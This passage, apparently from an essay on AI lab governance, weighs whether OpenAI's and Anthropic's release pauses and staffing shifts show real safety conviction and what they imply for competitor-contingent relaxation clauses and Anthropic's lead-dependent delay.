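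Conviction is the hardest motive to test. Moving senior researchers from capabilities to safety means giving up some capabilities work, so it is better evidence of conviction than an essay. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up is weak evidence either way, because most of the year it covers came before Amodei called for a slower pace.

The pauses count against the strongest version of the argument for competitor-contingent clauses, which is that a developer can't realistically hold back while its rivals continue. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back, although most of the delays whose length they disclosed lasted only weeks. Choosing to stop for six weeks is easier than promising in advance to stop for as long as safety requires, and Anthropic has not restored its promise to do that.

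These events don't settle whether a relaxation clause would weaken safeguards in practice, because OpenAI has not publicly had to decide whether to relax its safeguards with firm proof of a rival's carelessness and customers leaving. They also provide little evidence about Anthropic's lead-dependent delay, since the company never said it was well ahead. January could provide a better test. If a competitor has clearly overtaken Anthropic by then and Anthropic still extends its delay because its security isn't ready, it will have shown more restraint than its policy requires.
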